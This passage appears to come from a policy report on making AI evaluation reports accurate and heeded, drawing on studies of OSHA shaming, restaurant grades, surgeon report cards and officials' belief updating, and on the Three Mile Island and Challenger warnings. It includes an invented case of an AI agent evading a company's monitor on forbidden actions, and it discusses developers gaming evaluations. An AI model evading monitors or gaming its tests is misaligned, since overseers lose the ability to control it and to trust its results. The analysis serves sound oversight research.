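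A month later OSHA standardised its practice by having regional offices issue a press release when the penalties from an inspection reached $40,000 or, in some regions, $45,000. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this cutoff as a natural experiment. Workplaces with penalties just above the cutoff probably differ little from those just below it, except that OSHA publicises the violations of those above. The agency had not announced the cutoff, so employers had little chance to negotiate their penalties below it. IDP's *What are the impacts of disclosing workplace safety violations by companies?* gives the sample as 150,000 inspections.

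Johnson mainly studied workplaces near the publicised one. After a press release, other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres had 73% fewer violations. Johnson's 2017 draft reports a drop of 1.7 violations per workplace, so each would otherwise have had about 2.3. These workplaces also had fewer accidents serious enough to trigger an inspection. For comparison, earlier research cited in the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) found that an inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by 48%.

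The published paper estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release does. The 2017 draft found the same 73% effect but gave a conservative estimate of "at least 40" inspections. Because the comparison with inspections depends so much on the method of calculation, the 73% is the better number to remember.

Johnson could observe violations only at workplaces that OSHA inspected, and a press release might change which workplaces OSHA inspects. Johnson's paper deals with this problem in an appendix. The fall in serious accidents is also reassuring, because accidents happen whether or not an inspector had planned to visit.

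The effect also depended on union strength, with no improvement where unions were weak. Bad publicity probably gave workers something to bargain with, which led employers to fix hazards to avoid a costly dispute. A press release may do very little where nobody can put pressure on employers over violations. The policy was also easy to reverse. Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020), an opinion piece in favour of press releases, notes that the Trump administration discontinued them in 2017.

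### Restaurant hygiene grades

In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grades for restaurants to display in their windows. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that inspection scores rose by about 5% and that restaurants' revenue began to depend on them. They also found that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20% compared with the rest of California. The study became a standard example of the benefits of disclosure.

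Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, re-examined the health effect with more hospital data and new data on illnesses that doctors must report, and concluded that it did not hold up. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California in the years before the grades, and in 1998 illness fell sharply across the region. In an earlier version of the paper, Ho and colleagues applied the original method to other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading, and found the same apparent effect there.

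They also found that the original method often produces false positives over a short period, because a few outbreaks cause most of the hospital admissions. Methods that avoid these false positives lack the power to detect even a substantial effect in the same data.

In a published reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion but reported that the fall in Los Angeles, though pronounced compared with central and northern California, was statistically insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California. The grades may also have encouraged restaurants in neighbouring counties to clean up, and Johnson's results show that such spillovers can happen. The end of a regional salmonella outbreak could also explain the pattern, and is the simpler explanation because everyone agrees the outbreak happened. The health benefit is therefore unproven, though the data are too weak to rule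 it out.

Higher inspection scores don't prove that kitchens are cleaner, because scores also rise when inspectors grade more leniently. The Transparency Policy Project, which studies disclosure rules, reports some evidence that inspectors became more lenient over time. It also cites research by Daniel Ho that found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors' scores in New York. Posting grades in the window makes a low grade more damaging to the restaurant, which probably puts more pressure on inspectors not to give one.

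### Surgeons' report cards

New York and Pennsylvania published report cards on how heart bypass patients fared with particular hospitals or surgeons. Supporters expected that patients would choose better hospitals and that surgeons would improve. NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients* explains that sceptics worried surgeons would turn away very ill patients to protect their records.

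Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, examined the question with national data on patients in Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly covers older people. They followed patients who might undergo heart surgery, not only those who did, so they could see what happened to people whom surgeons turned away.

Both sides were partly right. Patients ended up at hospitals better suited to them, but surgeons and hospitals also became choosier about which patients they treated. According to a University of Bristol summary, hospitals performed fewer bypass operations on severely ill patients and used less effective treatments that the report cards did not cover. Dranove and colleagues found that, overall, patients used more medical resources and had worse health, and that this was particularly true of sicker patients. They concluded that the report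 cards had harmed patients and society, at least in the short run.

A surgeon's published death rate can improve while more patients die. Suppose a surgeon operates on 80 low-risk patients, of whom 2% die, and 20 high-risk patients, of whom 10% die. On average, 3.6 of the 100 patients die. If the surgeon stops accepting the high-risk patients, the published death rate falls to 2%. But if 15% of those patients die under the alternative treatment, deaths among the same 100 people rise to 4.6. Adjusting the published rate for patients' risk removes the incentive to turn them away only if the adjustment accounts for every risk the surgeon can see.

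Unlike the employers in the OSHA press releases, surgeons had a say in which cases counted towards their results. OSHA decides which workplaces to inspect, and an employer can't improve its record by sending the inspector elsewhere.

AI developers are more like the surgeons, because they mostly decide which models outsiders test and when. If regulators or customers began ranking developers by published evaluations, a developer could submit its safest versions, keep a riskier internal model out of testing, or train models to do well on the known tests. Average published results would then improve without any model in use becoming safer. A publication rule would reduce this gaming only if it also covered which models get tested.

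### How far this carries over to AI

AI evaluators can face a conflict of interest much like that of Gujarat's auditors. As a remedy, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of risks from general-purpose AI, proposes giving early access to outside auditors whom the developer did not select.

The usual safeguards may not be enough. Brundage and colleagues recommend public registers of conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods before staff move between auditors and the companies they audit, and limits on selling those companies other services. These are worthwhile, but they leave the developer free to choose a lenient evaluator. Gujarat's rules on certificates and rotation also let companies choose lenient auditors, and auditors there still falsified more than a quarter of the readings.

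Paying evaluators from a central fund would probably help less in AI than it did in Gujarat, because some evaluators depend on developers for access rather than money. Assigning evaluators to developers at random would reduce that dependence, but this would need a law requiring developers to give access to whichever evaluators the public authority sends.

*Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) discusses a similar arrangement in which a public body appoints private auditors. According to the paper, this would reduce conflicts of interest and bring in a wider range of expertise, but bureaucracy would cause delays and limit the supply of audits. Private auditors may also get less access to sensitive evidence than a public body would. An evaluator that sells the developer other services would still have a conflict of interest.

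The shortage of evaluators is a bigger obstacle. In the first year of the trial, 42 audit firms worked in the two Gujarat regions, and any of them could measure smoke from a textile plant. In late 2026, OpenAI had four embedded assessors, with different specialities. If only one evaluator can competently test what a model knows about biological weapons, a random draw will pick that evaluator every time. Duflo and colleagues also suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn a client's business, and the same applies to evaluators trying to understand a developer's internal systems.

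Having few evaluators might have one advantage, since Duflo and colleagues point out that auditors in concentrated markets have more reason to protect their reputations. But they add that American experience suggests this incentive doesn't keep reports reliable without regulatory oversight.

AI evaluations would also need more frequent back-checks. If each audit had an independent 20% chance of a back-check, a Gujarat team with 15 plants would have a 96% chance of at least one in a year. An AI evaluator that completes three evaluations would have a 49% chance. To raise that to 90%, someone would have to repeat more than half of all evaluations.

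Researchers could not repeat the Gujarat trial on AI developers, because there are too few of them. With six developers, there are only 20 ways to put three under a new system and three under the old one. Even if the new system made no difference, the three developers under it would rank as the three most honestly reported one time in 20, so the best possible result would be only weak evidence. Researchers could instead randomise individual evaluations, of which there are hundreds, although evaluators at the same company would still influence one another.

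The emission reading is the hardest part of the experiment to copy in AI evaluation. An engineering college could measure the same pollutant at the same chimney with the same equipment, and any large difference between the readings had to be explained. Some AI results can be checked in a similar way. A second evaluator could rerun a hacking test on a saved copy of the same model, with the same tools and settings, and compare the scores. Repeating randomly chosen tests would be an inexpensive way to find out how accurate published scores are, even without changing how evaluators get their work.

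But the most important findings are often judgements, such as whether a developer's safeguards would stop a model from causing serious harm. Two honest evaluators could disagree because they weigh the evidence differently. An accuracy bonus would reward them for predicting each other's opinion and discourage an evaluator who had noticed something new. For judgements, a safer approach would be to have a second evaluator review the evidence and publish any disagreement, without tying anyone's pay to agreement.

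The publication studies also apply only partly to AI developers. Johnson measured the effect of press coverage on employers who rarely got any. The large AI developers are in the news every day, so one more critical article may not change much. But they all know what happens to their competitors. Skilled AI researchers are also hard to replace, so the developers' staff may have some of the bargaining power that unions gave workers in Johnson's study.

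## Experiments on whether officials act on what they are told

The Gujarat and OSHA studies measured what companies did once reports became more accurate or more public. Other researchers have studied whether officials act on findings they have read and understood, in cases involving tax letters, school programmes and climate reports. Acting on the evidence in these cases was mostly cheap and uncontroversial, so officials probably respond less when a finding would delay a product or annoy a powerful company.

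### Cities that ran their own trials

DellaVigna, Kim and Linos followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 US cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, an organisation that applies behavioural science to public services. Each trial tested a redesigned letter, email or other message, such as a simpler notice about an unpaid traffic fine. On average, the new messages raised the share of people who did what the city wanted by 1.9 percentage points, from about 15%.

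These findings reached the people who could use them more easily than most findings do. City staff helped design the trials and settled most legal and political objections beforehand. Afterwards the city received a presentation and a report a few pages long. Years later, 14 of the 15 staff members who said they remembered the results recalled them correctly.

DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024) found in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* that cities went on to use a tested message after only 20 of 73 trials, or 27%. In 45% of the trials, at least one new version had produced a statistically significant improvement. The 27% slightly understates the trials' influence, because some cities used the ideas in other messages.

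The strength of the evidence made little difference. Cities adopted the new message 30% of the time when it had a significant positive effect and 25% of the time when it had a negative one. Adoption rose from 17% in the third of trials with the smallest effects to 38% in the third with the largest. With about 24 trials in each third, this difference could be due to chance, and by a rough calculation the true difference could be anywhere from slightly below zero to 45 percentage points. The cities may therefore have responded to effect size a fair amount, though less than researchers and practitioners had forecast.

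Adoption depended most on whether the city had already been sending a similar message before the trial. Cities adopted the new version after 14 of the 21 trials (67%) where they had, compared with 6 of the 52 (12%) where the trial introduced a new message. Forecasters had expected a gap of 11 percentage points, not 55.

DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this to organisational inertia. A city that already sends a letter has staff and a routine for sending it, so adopting the finding only means changing the words. For a new letter, someone has to set up that routine. When a city did not adopt a new message, it sent nothing at all after the trial. The gap also appeared between trials in the same city, and for online messages that cost almost nothing to send. But whether a trial tested an old or a new message was not random, so officials may have cared more about the subjects they already wrote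 to people about.

The researchers also asked city employees what would have helped them adopt successful messages. The employees ranked priority from their leaders near the top, and stronger evidence and simple reminders at the bottom.

This suggests that AI evaluators should find out before a test begins which existing decision the result could change. A developer that already reviews safety before each release can add a new result to that review fairly easily. Acting on a finding about how staff use AI agents inside the company may require a new procedure, a budget and someone to run it. The comparison is loose, because heeding a warning often means stopping something, and inertia then makes that harder even when a routine exists.

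### Mayors who heard the research

Brazilian mayors responded more than one might expect from the American cities' record. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 1,818 mayors at a national convention in late 2016, shortly before their new terms began. The researchers invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters persuade people to pay their taxes. The presenter avoided jargon, showed a sample letter and handed out a printed summary.

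The researchers telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later. About 32% of the control group were sending some form of tax reminder. Attending the session raised the probability of sending one by about 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly zero to 21). The estimate was similar when the researchers used only the answers of tax officials, who had less reason than the mayors to please them.

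Only 38% of the invited mayors attended, however, so the average increase across everyone invited was about four points. An evaluator who publishes a report and invites officials to a briefing should expect an effect closer to the smaller figure, because many of them won't come.

The letters were cheap, politically safe and likely to bring in money. The experiment also can't rule out that mayors would have responded just as much to a clear recommendation from a trusted organisation without any mention of studies.

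In a second experiment, Hjort and colleagues measured beliefs by asking 764 Brazilian officials, nearly half of them mayors, how much an early childhood programme would improve children's test scores in their own municipality. Each official then had 100 tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States and could offer some of them in exchange for the result of one study. On average, they offered 45 tickets, worth about $36. Most received the result regardless of their offer, so the researchers could also see how less interested officials responded.

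The officials gave the first study's result a weight of about 0.37 and gave most of the remaining weight to their previous opinion. They gave the second study's result a weight of about 0.26. If an official thought an AI safeguard failed 5% of the time and two successive reports put the figure at 23%, these weights would raise the official's estimate to about 12% after the first report and 15% after the second. A single surprising report may therefore leave an official well short of the evaluator's conclusion, though this isn't necessarily unreasonable, since one study can be wrong.

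Officials also differed widely from the averages. The survey recorded no change in the estimates of about 28% of them, although some may have made changes too small for it to detect.

### Good news and uncertainty

Officials might also give more weight to results they like. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) tested this with 400 people recruited mainly at the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, and the rest were aid agency staff and researchers. Participants estimated how likely different effects of a programme on school enrolment were, saw invented results from two studies, and then estimated again. One of the results was randomly chosen to be either two percentage points better or two points worse than the participant had expected.

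Participants gave more weight to the good news, by about 0.17 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the new result and 1 means adopting it completely. But only 55% of the answers fell between 0 and 1. When Vivalt and Coville kept only those answers, the difference shrank to between 0.05 and 0.08 and could have been due to chance.

Hjort and colleagues found no such bias among the Brazilian officials. They estimated the difference at 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.11 to 0.15, which overlaps the interval around the 0.17. Both studies are therefore compatible with a modest preference for good news. In both, good news meant that a programme worked better than expected, and the participants had little to lose if it didn't. A minister who has publicly backed an AI company has more at stake, and neither experiment can show how much that matters.

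The evidence on how readers respond to uncertainty is also mixed. Vivalt and Coville showed some participants narrow confidence intervals and others wide ones. In theory, readers should give much less weight to a result with a wide interval. Participants adjusted less than they should have, but this was statistically significant in only some tests. In a simulation based on the estimated biases, a typical participant who had read six studies would have a 95% range 2.2 percentage points wide, compared with 3.2 points for an ideal reader who started with the same beliefs. The participant would also think the programme about 9% more effective than the ideal reader would.

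Yet uncertainty did affect how people divided real money. A group of 308 participants split funds between cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that the researchers would carry out one person's choice. Those who saw wide intervals for cash transfers gave 8.4 percentage points less to the transfers and 5.7 points more to research. People can apparently respond sensibly to uncertainty when they have the option of finding out more. An AI evaluator could offer a similar option by saying which further test would settle the question and how long it would take.

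Vivalt and Coville also found that people paid more attention to a study's precision when they saw the number of participants than when they saw the equivalent confidence interval. The Brazilian officials, who saw sample sizes, gave larger studies more weight, but still not enough. A Colombian study had 10.9 times as many participants as a Jamaican one. By the researchers' approximate calculation, officials should have given it 10.9 times as much weight relative to their previous opinions, but they gave it only 1.8 times as much.

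Readers can also misunderstand words that express probability. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate science, gives phrases such as "very likely" fixed meanings, in that case a probability above 90%. In a 2009 experiment, David Budescu and colleagues asked volunteers what probabilities they understood by such phrases in sentences from the panel's reports. The answers varied widely and often differed from the official definitions, even when the volunteers could consult them. Answers were closer to the definitions when the sentences included the numbers beside the words. The volunteers were members of the public, and officials who read such reports every week may do better.

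### Guidance for reports on AI

Two recent sets of guidance try to improve the content of AI evaluation reports. Canada's guidance, from ISED, asks evaluators to begin with the purpose of the test and the kind of use it represents. A model's answer to one ordinary question, for example, reveals little about what a determined criminal could get from it after hundreds of attempts. The guidance also asks evaluators to explain how they scored the answers, whether people checked any automatic scoring, and which model version and settings they used.

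ISED recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% interval from 74% to 89%. A second model that scored 87 would have an interval from about 79% to 92%, so the reader shouldn't conclude that it is better. Vivalt and Coville's results suggest printing the number of questions next to the interval, since readers may give more attention to that number.

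The guidance favours openness by default but lists three kinds of material to withhold: dangerous content, ways to get round safeguards, and test questions that could end up in later models' training data. It proposes different levels of detail for the public, developers, and trusted bodies such as governments. It also warns that overly rigid reporting formats could encourage gaming, as the surgeons' report cards did.

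*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025) proposes a more detailed checklist for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The checklist has 28 criteria in six categories, with examples of good reporting. Developers can use it to write their reports, and outsiders can use it to assess them. McCaslin and colleagues argued that existing reports often gave outsiders too little information to judge the quality of the tests.

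*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three developers' reports from spring 2025 with these criteria. All three came out before STREAM, so the comparison provides a baseline for later reports but can't show whether developers follow the standard. The paper argues that fuller public reporting would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements to the tests.

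Both sets of guidance are mainly about giving readers enough information to judge a test. That matters most to experts, who can find a flaw only if the report describes the method. A report that met all 28 criteria wouldn't necessarily help a minister with ten minutes to read it, and might be too long to read in that time. Neither document reports an experiment in which officials made better decisions because a report followed the guidance.

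### One finding in two forms

The following illustration is invented. A developer wants to let a new AI agent work on its servers overnight with no staff on duty. An outside evaluator tests whether the company's monitoring system would notice if the agent did something forbidden. In the first form, the evaluator reports a table of scores:

| Test (invented results) | Previous model | New model |
|---|---|---|
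| Forbidden actions the monitor caught | 96% | 82% |
| Ordinary actions the monitor wrongly flagged | 3% | 3% |
| Office tasks the model completed | 61% | 74% |

In the second form, the evaluator writes a statement:

> The monitoring system misses more forbidden actions by the new model than by the previous one. We had each model attempt 100 forbidden actions on a copy of the company's servers. The monitor missed 18 of the new model's attempts (95% confidence interval 12% to 27%) and 4 of the previous model's (2% to 10%). The new model almost certainly (over 99%) evades the monitor more often on tasks like these. We did not test several agents working together, or attempts lasting more than an hour. The result is relevant to Thursday's decision about whether the new model may work overnight without staff on duty, but not to the public product, which cannot reach these servers.

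The experiments give the most support to two features of the statement. It gives the number of attempts the evaluator made, and Vivalt and Coville found that people respond better to sample sizes than to intervals alone. It also puts a number beside "almost certain", which helped readers in Budescu's research. Both findings are about how people understood a result, and the researchers did not check whether those people made different decisions.

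Indirect evidence supports including the sentence about Thursday's decision. American cities mostly adopted findings that fitted an existing routine, and the sentence ties the result to a meeting that will happen anyway. But the cities had those routines regardless of what the reports contained, and nobody has shown that naming a decision in a report has the same effect. If the company had no such meeting, the sentence could not create one, but a duty to reply by a deadline might.

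Listing what the evaluator did not test might help readers, but this is unproven. There is some evidence that readers don't think of such limits themselves. When Vivalt and Coville asked participants to explain their estimates, very few mentioned differences between places, although they had been told that the studies were replications. The Brazilian officials gave about as much weight to studies from the United States as to those from Colombia and Jamaica. Stating the limits might correct this, but readers might also skip them.

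It is also only plausible that opening with a plain claim helps. Hjort and colleagues used simple language and a short printed summary, but they had no comparison group that received the same research as a table. The statement also reports the actions the monitor missed, while the table reports those it caught. A rise in misses from 4 to 18 sounds much worse than a fall in the catch rate from 96% to 82%, although the results are the same. None of the four studies tested the effect of reporting misses instead of catches.

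But the statement leaves out the false alarms, which did not change, and the new model's better performance at office work, which a manager would reasonably want to weigh against the risk. Like the salesman in Milgrom's model, an evaluator who chooses what a busy reader sees can mislead without printing a false number. The evaluator could publish the table under the statement so that readers can check for this, and could also add a redaction statement.

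Researchers could compare the table with the statement more easily than they could test a new way of choosing evaluators. They could randomly assign officials to see the same finding in one form or the other, then ask whether they would approve the overnight work. If 30% of those who saw the table refused and 50% of those who saw the statement did, about 90 officials in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Vivalt and Coville recruited more than twice that many people. The researchers would also need to test both forms with a reassuring finding, where approval was the right decision, to learn whether the statement led to better decisions or only more cautious ones.

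## Historical warnings that were lost, overridden or delivered

The officials in those experiments had little to lose by accepting a finding. In the four cases below, accepting one would have meant changing the instructions at nuclear plants, postponing a shuttle launch, calling off a war or confronting a secretive government. None involves AI, but official inquiries and inspectors' own reports show fairly precisely where each finding stopped or got through.

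### Three Mile Island, 1979

On March 28, 1979, an accident badly damaged the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The water in the reactor is kept far above its normal boiling point. A tank called the pressurizer, which holds water and steam, keeps the pressure high enough to stop it boiling, as Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *An extremely small malfunction and then something terrible happened* (1979) explains. That morning a relief valve at the top of the tank opened, as it should have, but then stuck open, and water escaped for more than two hours. According to the official inquiry, the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, a light in the control room led the operators to believe the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it.

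Emergency pumps started automatically. But the water level in the pressurizer was rising, and the operators had learned not to let the tank fill up, so they cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The rising level was misleading because steam forming elsewhere in the system was pushing water up into the tank while the reactor as a whole was losing it. The commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck, if the operators had left the pumps alone.

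Operators had made the same mistake 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The valve stuck, the water level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators interfered with the pumps. The plant was running at only 9% power, and a backup valve stopped the leak after about 20 minutes, so there were no serious consequences.

Babcock & Wilcox, the manufacturer, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) investigated the incident. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote that at full power it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered. An NRC official pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to make this error. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company, independently analysed the problem and sent the result to Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC. Neither told the companies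 running the plants how operators should respond.

Babcock & Wilcox engineer Bert Dunn proposed new instructions for operators 13 months before the Three Mile Island accident. The department that dealt with customers worried that following them might fill the reactor's cooling system completely, and in August 1978 it asked another department to settle the question. It still had no answer when the accident happened the following March. The Kemeny Commission wrote that Dunn's warning "fell between the cracks" and could have prevented the accident.

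The finding was lost at release, because it never left the organisations that had it. Nobody seems to have decided to suppress it. Protection for dissenters would have helped little, since Dunn wrote bluntly and his employer did not silence him. A clearer memo might not have helped either. If there had been a duty to tell every customer about such incidents by a deadline, the two departments would have had to settle their disagreement, or at least tell the plants about it.

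But such a duty can be overdone. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the control room had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. A plant that received every engineer's memo could have a similar problem. The NRC also had a study, published in 1974, which implied, according to the commission, that the industry should have expected an accident of this kind by 1979. The NRC had not used the study systematically, so that finding was lost at the response stage.

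### The night before Challenger's launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets that a primary and a secondary rubber O-ring were supposed to seal. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* reconstructed, largely from testimony, how objections to the launch failed to reach the people who approved it.

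NASA approved launches through a chain of four levels. Contractors certified their parts at Level IV. Project managers, in this case at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, were Level III. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, was Level II, and Jesse Moore at NASA headquarters was Level I.

On the afternoon before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, learned that the forecast for launch time was about 26°F. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F. The engineers feared that cold rubber would seal the joint too slowly. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, compared it to pushing a brick rather than a sponge into a crack.

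Thiokol raised the problem with Marshall in a conference call at 5:45 p.m. Two Marshall managers on the call understood it differently. Judson Lovingood thought Thiokol was recommending a delay and suggested telling Aldrich, but Stanley Reinartz, who ran Marshall's shuttle office, thought it was raising questions that needed looking into and decided not to tell Aldrich.

On a second call, at 8:45, Thiokol's head of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below 53°F. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, disputed the reasoning and objected to setting a new launch rule on the eve of a launch. Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer and took about 30.

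Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. Boisjoly testified that a senior executive then asked Lund "to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers reversed the recommendation. When the call resumed, Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

Lund explained afterwards that Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that it was ready to fly. That evening it found itself trying to prove that the rocket would fail, and it couldn't. No shuttle had flown in such cold, so nobody could have proved that the rocket would work either, and the decision depended on which side had to supply the proof.

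The engineers' finding was lost twice. Thiokol's managers replaced it in drafting, when they sent Marshall a signed recommendation to launch. Marshall's managers then lost it at release, when they failed to pass on what they had heard. At about 11:30 p.m. Mulloy telephoned Aldrich, who was further up the chain, to say that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes. The written launch criteria required a discussion of recovery weather. Mulloy did not mention the engineers' concern about the O-rings, because no criterion covered the temperature of the joints and he considered the matter a Level III issue that had been resolved.

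At 5 a.m. Mulloy and Reinartz told Marshall's director, William Lucas, that some people at Thiokol had been worried about the weather but that everyone now agreed. Lucas told nobody else. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*, he testified that the "reporting chain" did not require him to. The Online Ethics Center recounts that the commission learned of the conference call from Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative in Florida.

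The commission thought it highly unlikely that NASA would have launched if the decision-makers had known all the facts. Lucas testified that he would have objected if he had known how many engineers opposed the launch. After seven deaths, witnesses had reasons to say this. Hardy's statement is better evidence because he made it before the launch. If Thiokol had kept to its first recommendation, Marshall would probably have accepted it reluctantly.

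A rule that any contractor's objection must go to Level I, even after the contractor withdraws it, would have directly addressed the second loss. The engineers could have dissented when Reinartz asked for comments, but only by contradicting their own managers in front of the customer. Boisjoly told the commission that managers were entitled to hear an engineer and then decide. In his later essay *Ethical Decisions*, he called the private discussion an unethical way to make the decision.

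### One in 100 or one in 100,000

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, wrote a separate appendix, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 flights to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates of the risk, and management gave the very low ones. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

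Challenger's last flight was the shuttle programme's 25th. At the engineers' estimate of a 1 in 100 risk per flight, the chance of at least one loss by then was about 22% (1 − 0.99²⁵). At 1 in 100,000 it was 0.025%, so a loss was nearly 900 times as likely if the engineers were right. The programme ended in 2011, having lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' figure. They might have wanted to reassure the government and keep their funding, or they might have believed the figure, which would mean that they had almost no communication with their own engineers. If the managers were exaggerating, somebody has to check their public claims, but if they believed the figure, somebody has to get the engineers' estimate to them. Asking engineers and managers separately for an estimate, as Feynman did, exposes the gap in either case and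 takes little effort.

Feynman's appendix was itself almost lost. He later said he had threatened to take his name off the report unless the commission printed the appendix as he had written it. The commission put it in the second volume.

### The dispute over the charts

Edward Tufte, a specialist in data graphics, argued in *Visual Explanations* (1997) that the engineers who opposed launching the space shuttle Challenger were right about the danger but lost the argument because their charts were poor. Thiokol had faxed about 14 charts, some handwritten, and none plotted damage against temperature for all the earlier flights. Tufte drew one that did and extended its temperature scale down to the launch-day forecast, which was far colder than any flight on the chart. He thought nobody who saw it would have risked the launch.

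The data show a pattern once assembled. The Rogers Commission counted heat damage to O-rings on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four flights at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four of the coldest flights being among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the commission drew the dividing line after seeing the results. NASA officials told the commission that they had resisted the engineers' advice because the data "didn't hold together", which fits Tufte's diagnosis.

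Wade Robison, Boisjoly and two colleagues replied in *Representation and Misrepresentation* (2002) that Tufte's chart used temperatures the engineers did not have that night. They said it also mixed O-ring and air temperatures, which can be quite different, and that its damage index tracked the wrong effect. The engineers were mainly worried about blow-by, in which hot gas gets past the primary ring before it seals, but Tufte's index gave much of its weight to erosion of the rings.

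Testimony from 1986 supports the reply. Boisjoly's case rested mainly on two flights. Much more soot had got past the primary ring on the flight at 53°F than on the one at 75°F, but someone on the call objected that the warm flight had leaked too. A graph of two points is weak evidence, however well it is drawn. Boisjoly admitted that he couldn't quantify his concern, and said he had been trying since October to get data on how well cold rubber springs back.

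The charts did persuade Thiokol's own managers, who presented the engineers' conclusion to NASA as the company's position. They reversed it after NASA, their customer, objected, and a scatterplot probably would not have removed that pressure. Aldrich and Moore weren't on the call, so they would not have seen a better chart.

Tufte's general advice to plot every case is still good, because readers who see only the failures cannot tell whether failures happen more often under particular conditions. The misunderstanding on the first call suggests an even easier improvement, which is to begin with a recommendation that nobody can mistake for a question.

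### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan's book *The Challenger Launch Decision* appeared on the tenth anniversary of the disaster, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. Vaughan concluded that managers followed the safety rules when they decided to launch, and that this was how the disaster happened. Many people had concluded that the managers broke those rules under pressure to launch.

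According to Vaughan, engineers had not expected hot gas to damage the O-rings at all. When it did, they investigated, found reasons to think the damage was tolerable, recorded those reasons and approved the next flight. Later damage then looked normal because it resembled damage they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, meaning that people inside the organisation stopped seeing departures from the designers' predictions as deviant.

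Some of the testimony fits this well. During Thiokol's private discussion, managers were reassured by tests in which an O-ring still sealed after technicians had cut an eighth of an inch out of it. The designers had not planned for damaged rings, but by 1986 people were arguing about how much damage a ring could survive. Mulloy relied on the 24 earlier launches under the existing criteria. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because even if each launch had a 5% chance of disaster, there would be a 29% chance of 24 successes in a row (0.95²⁴).

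The Rogers Commission was harsher about the managers. It wrote that NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognise the faulty joint as a problem, then failed to fix it and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. It added that NASA minimised the problem in briefings and reports to management. After an O-ring failed in 1985, Marshall placed a formal constraint on further launches, and Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row without Aldrich or Moore knowing. The commission considered this a failure to report, whereas Vaughan regarded waivers as an official procedure that Marshall used as intended.

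Both can be right, because Mulloy could have followed a procedure that left his superiors uninformed. If Vaughan is right, though, looking for misconduct would not have prevented the accident, and a hotline for reporting broken rules would have received no calls about the O-rings. An outsider with no part in the earlier approvals would have been better placed to ask why anyone was accepting damage to a seal. Vaughan's theory is less helpful in explaining Boisjoly and Thompson, who had also seen the damage for years but still objected. The forecast cold was a clear departure from past experience, and insiders may need a change that visible before they notice a problem.

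### Iraq, 2002 to 2003

In November 2002 the United Nations Security Council gave Iraq a final opportunity to disarm and sent weapons inspectors back. Hans Blix led the inspectors responsible for chemical and biological weapons and missiles. Mohamed ElBaradei headed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which dealt with nuclear weapons. Both men reported to the Council in person and in public, so their findings reached the decision-makers without passing through a chain of managers.

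They gave their first main reports on January 27, 2003, after 60 days of work, according to the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*. ElBaradei had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The United States had said that Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, but ElBaradei said they appeared to be for ordinary rockets. Blix was much more critical of Iraq. He said it was opening its sites but had not genuinely accepted disarmament and could not account for some of its old chemical and biological weapons.

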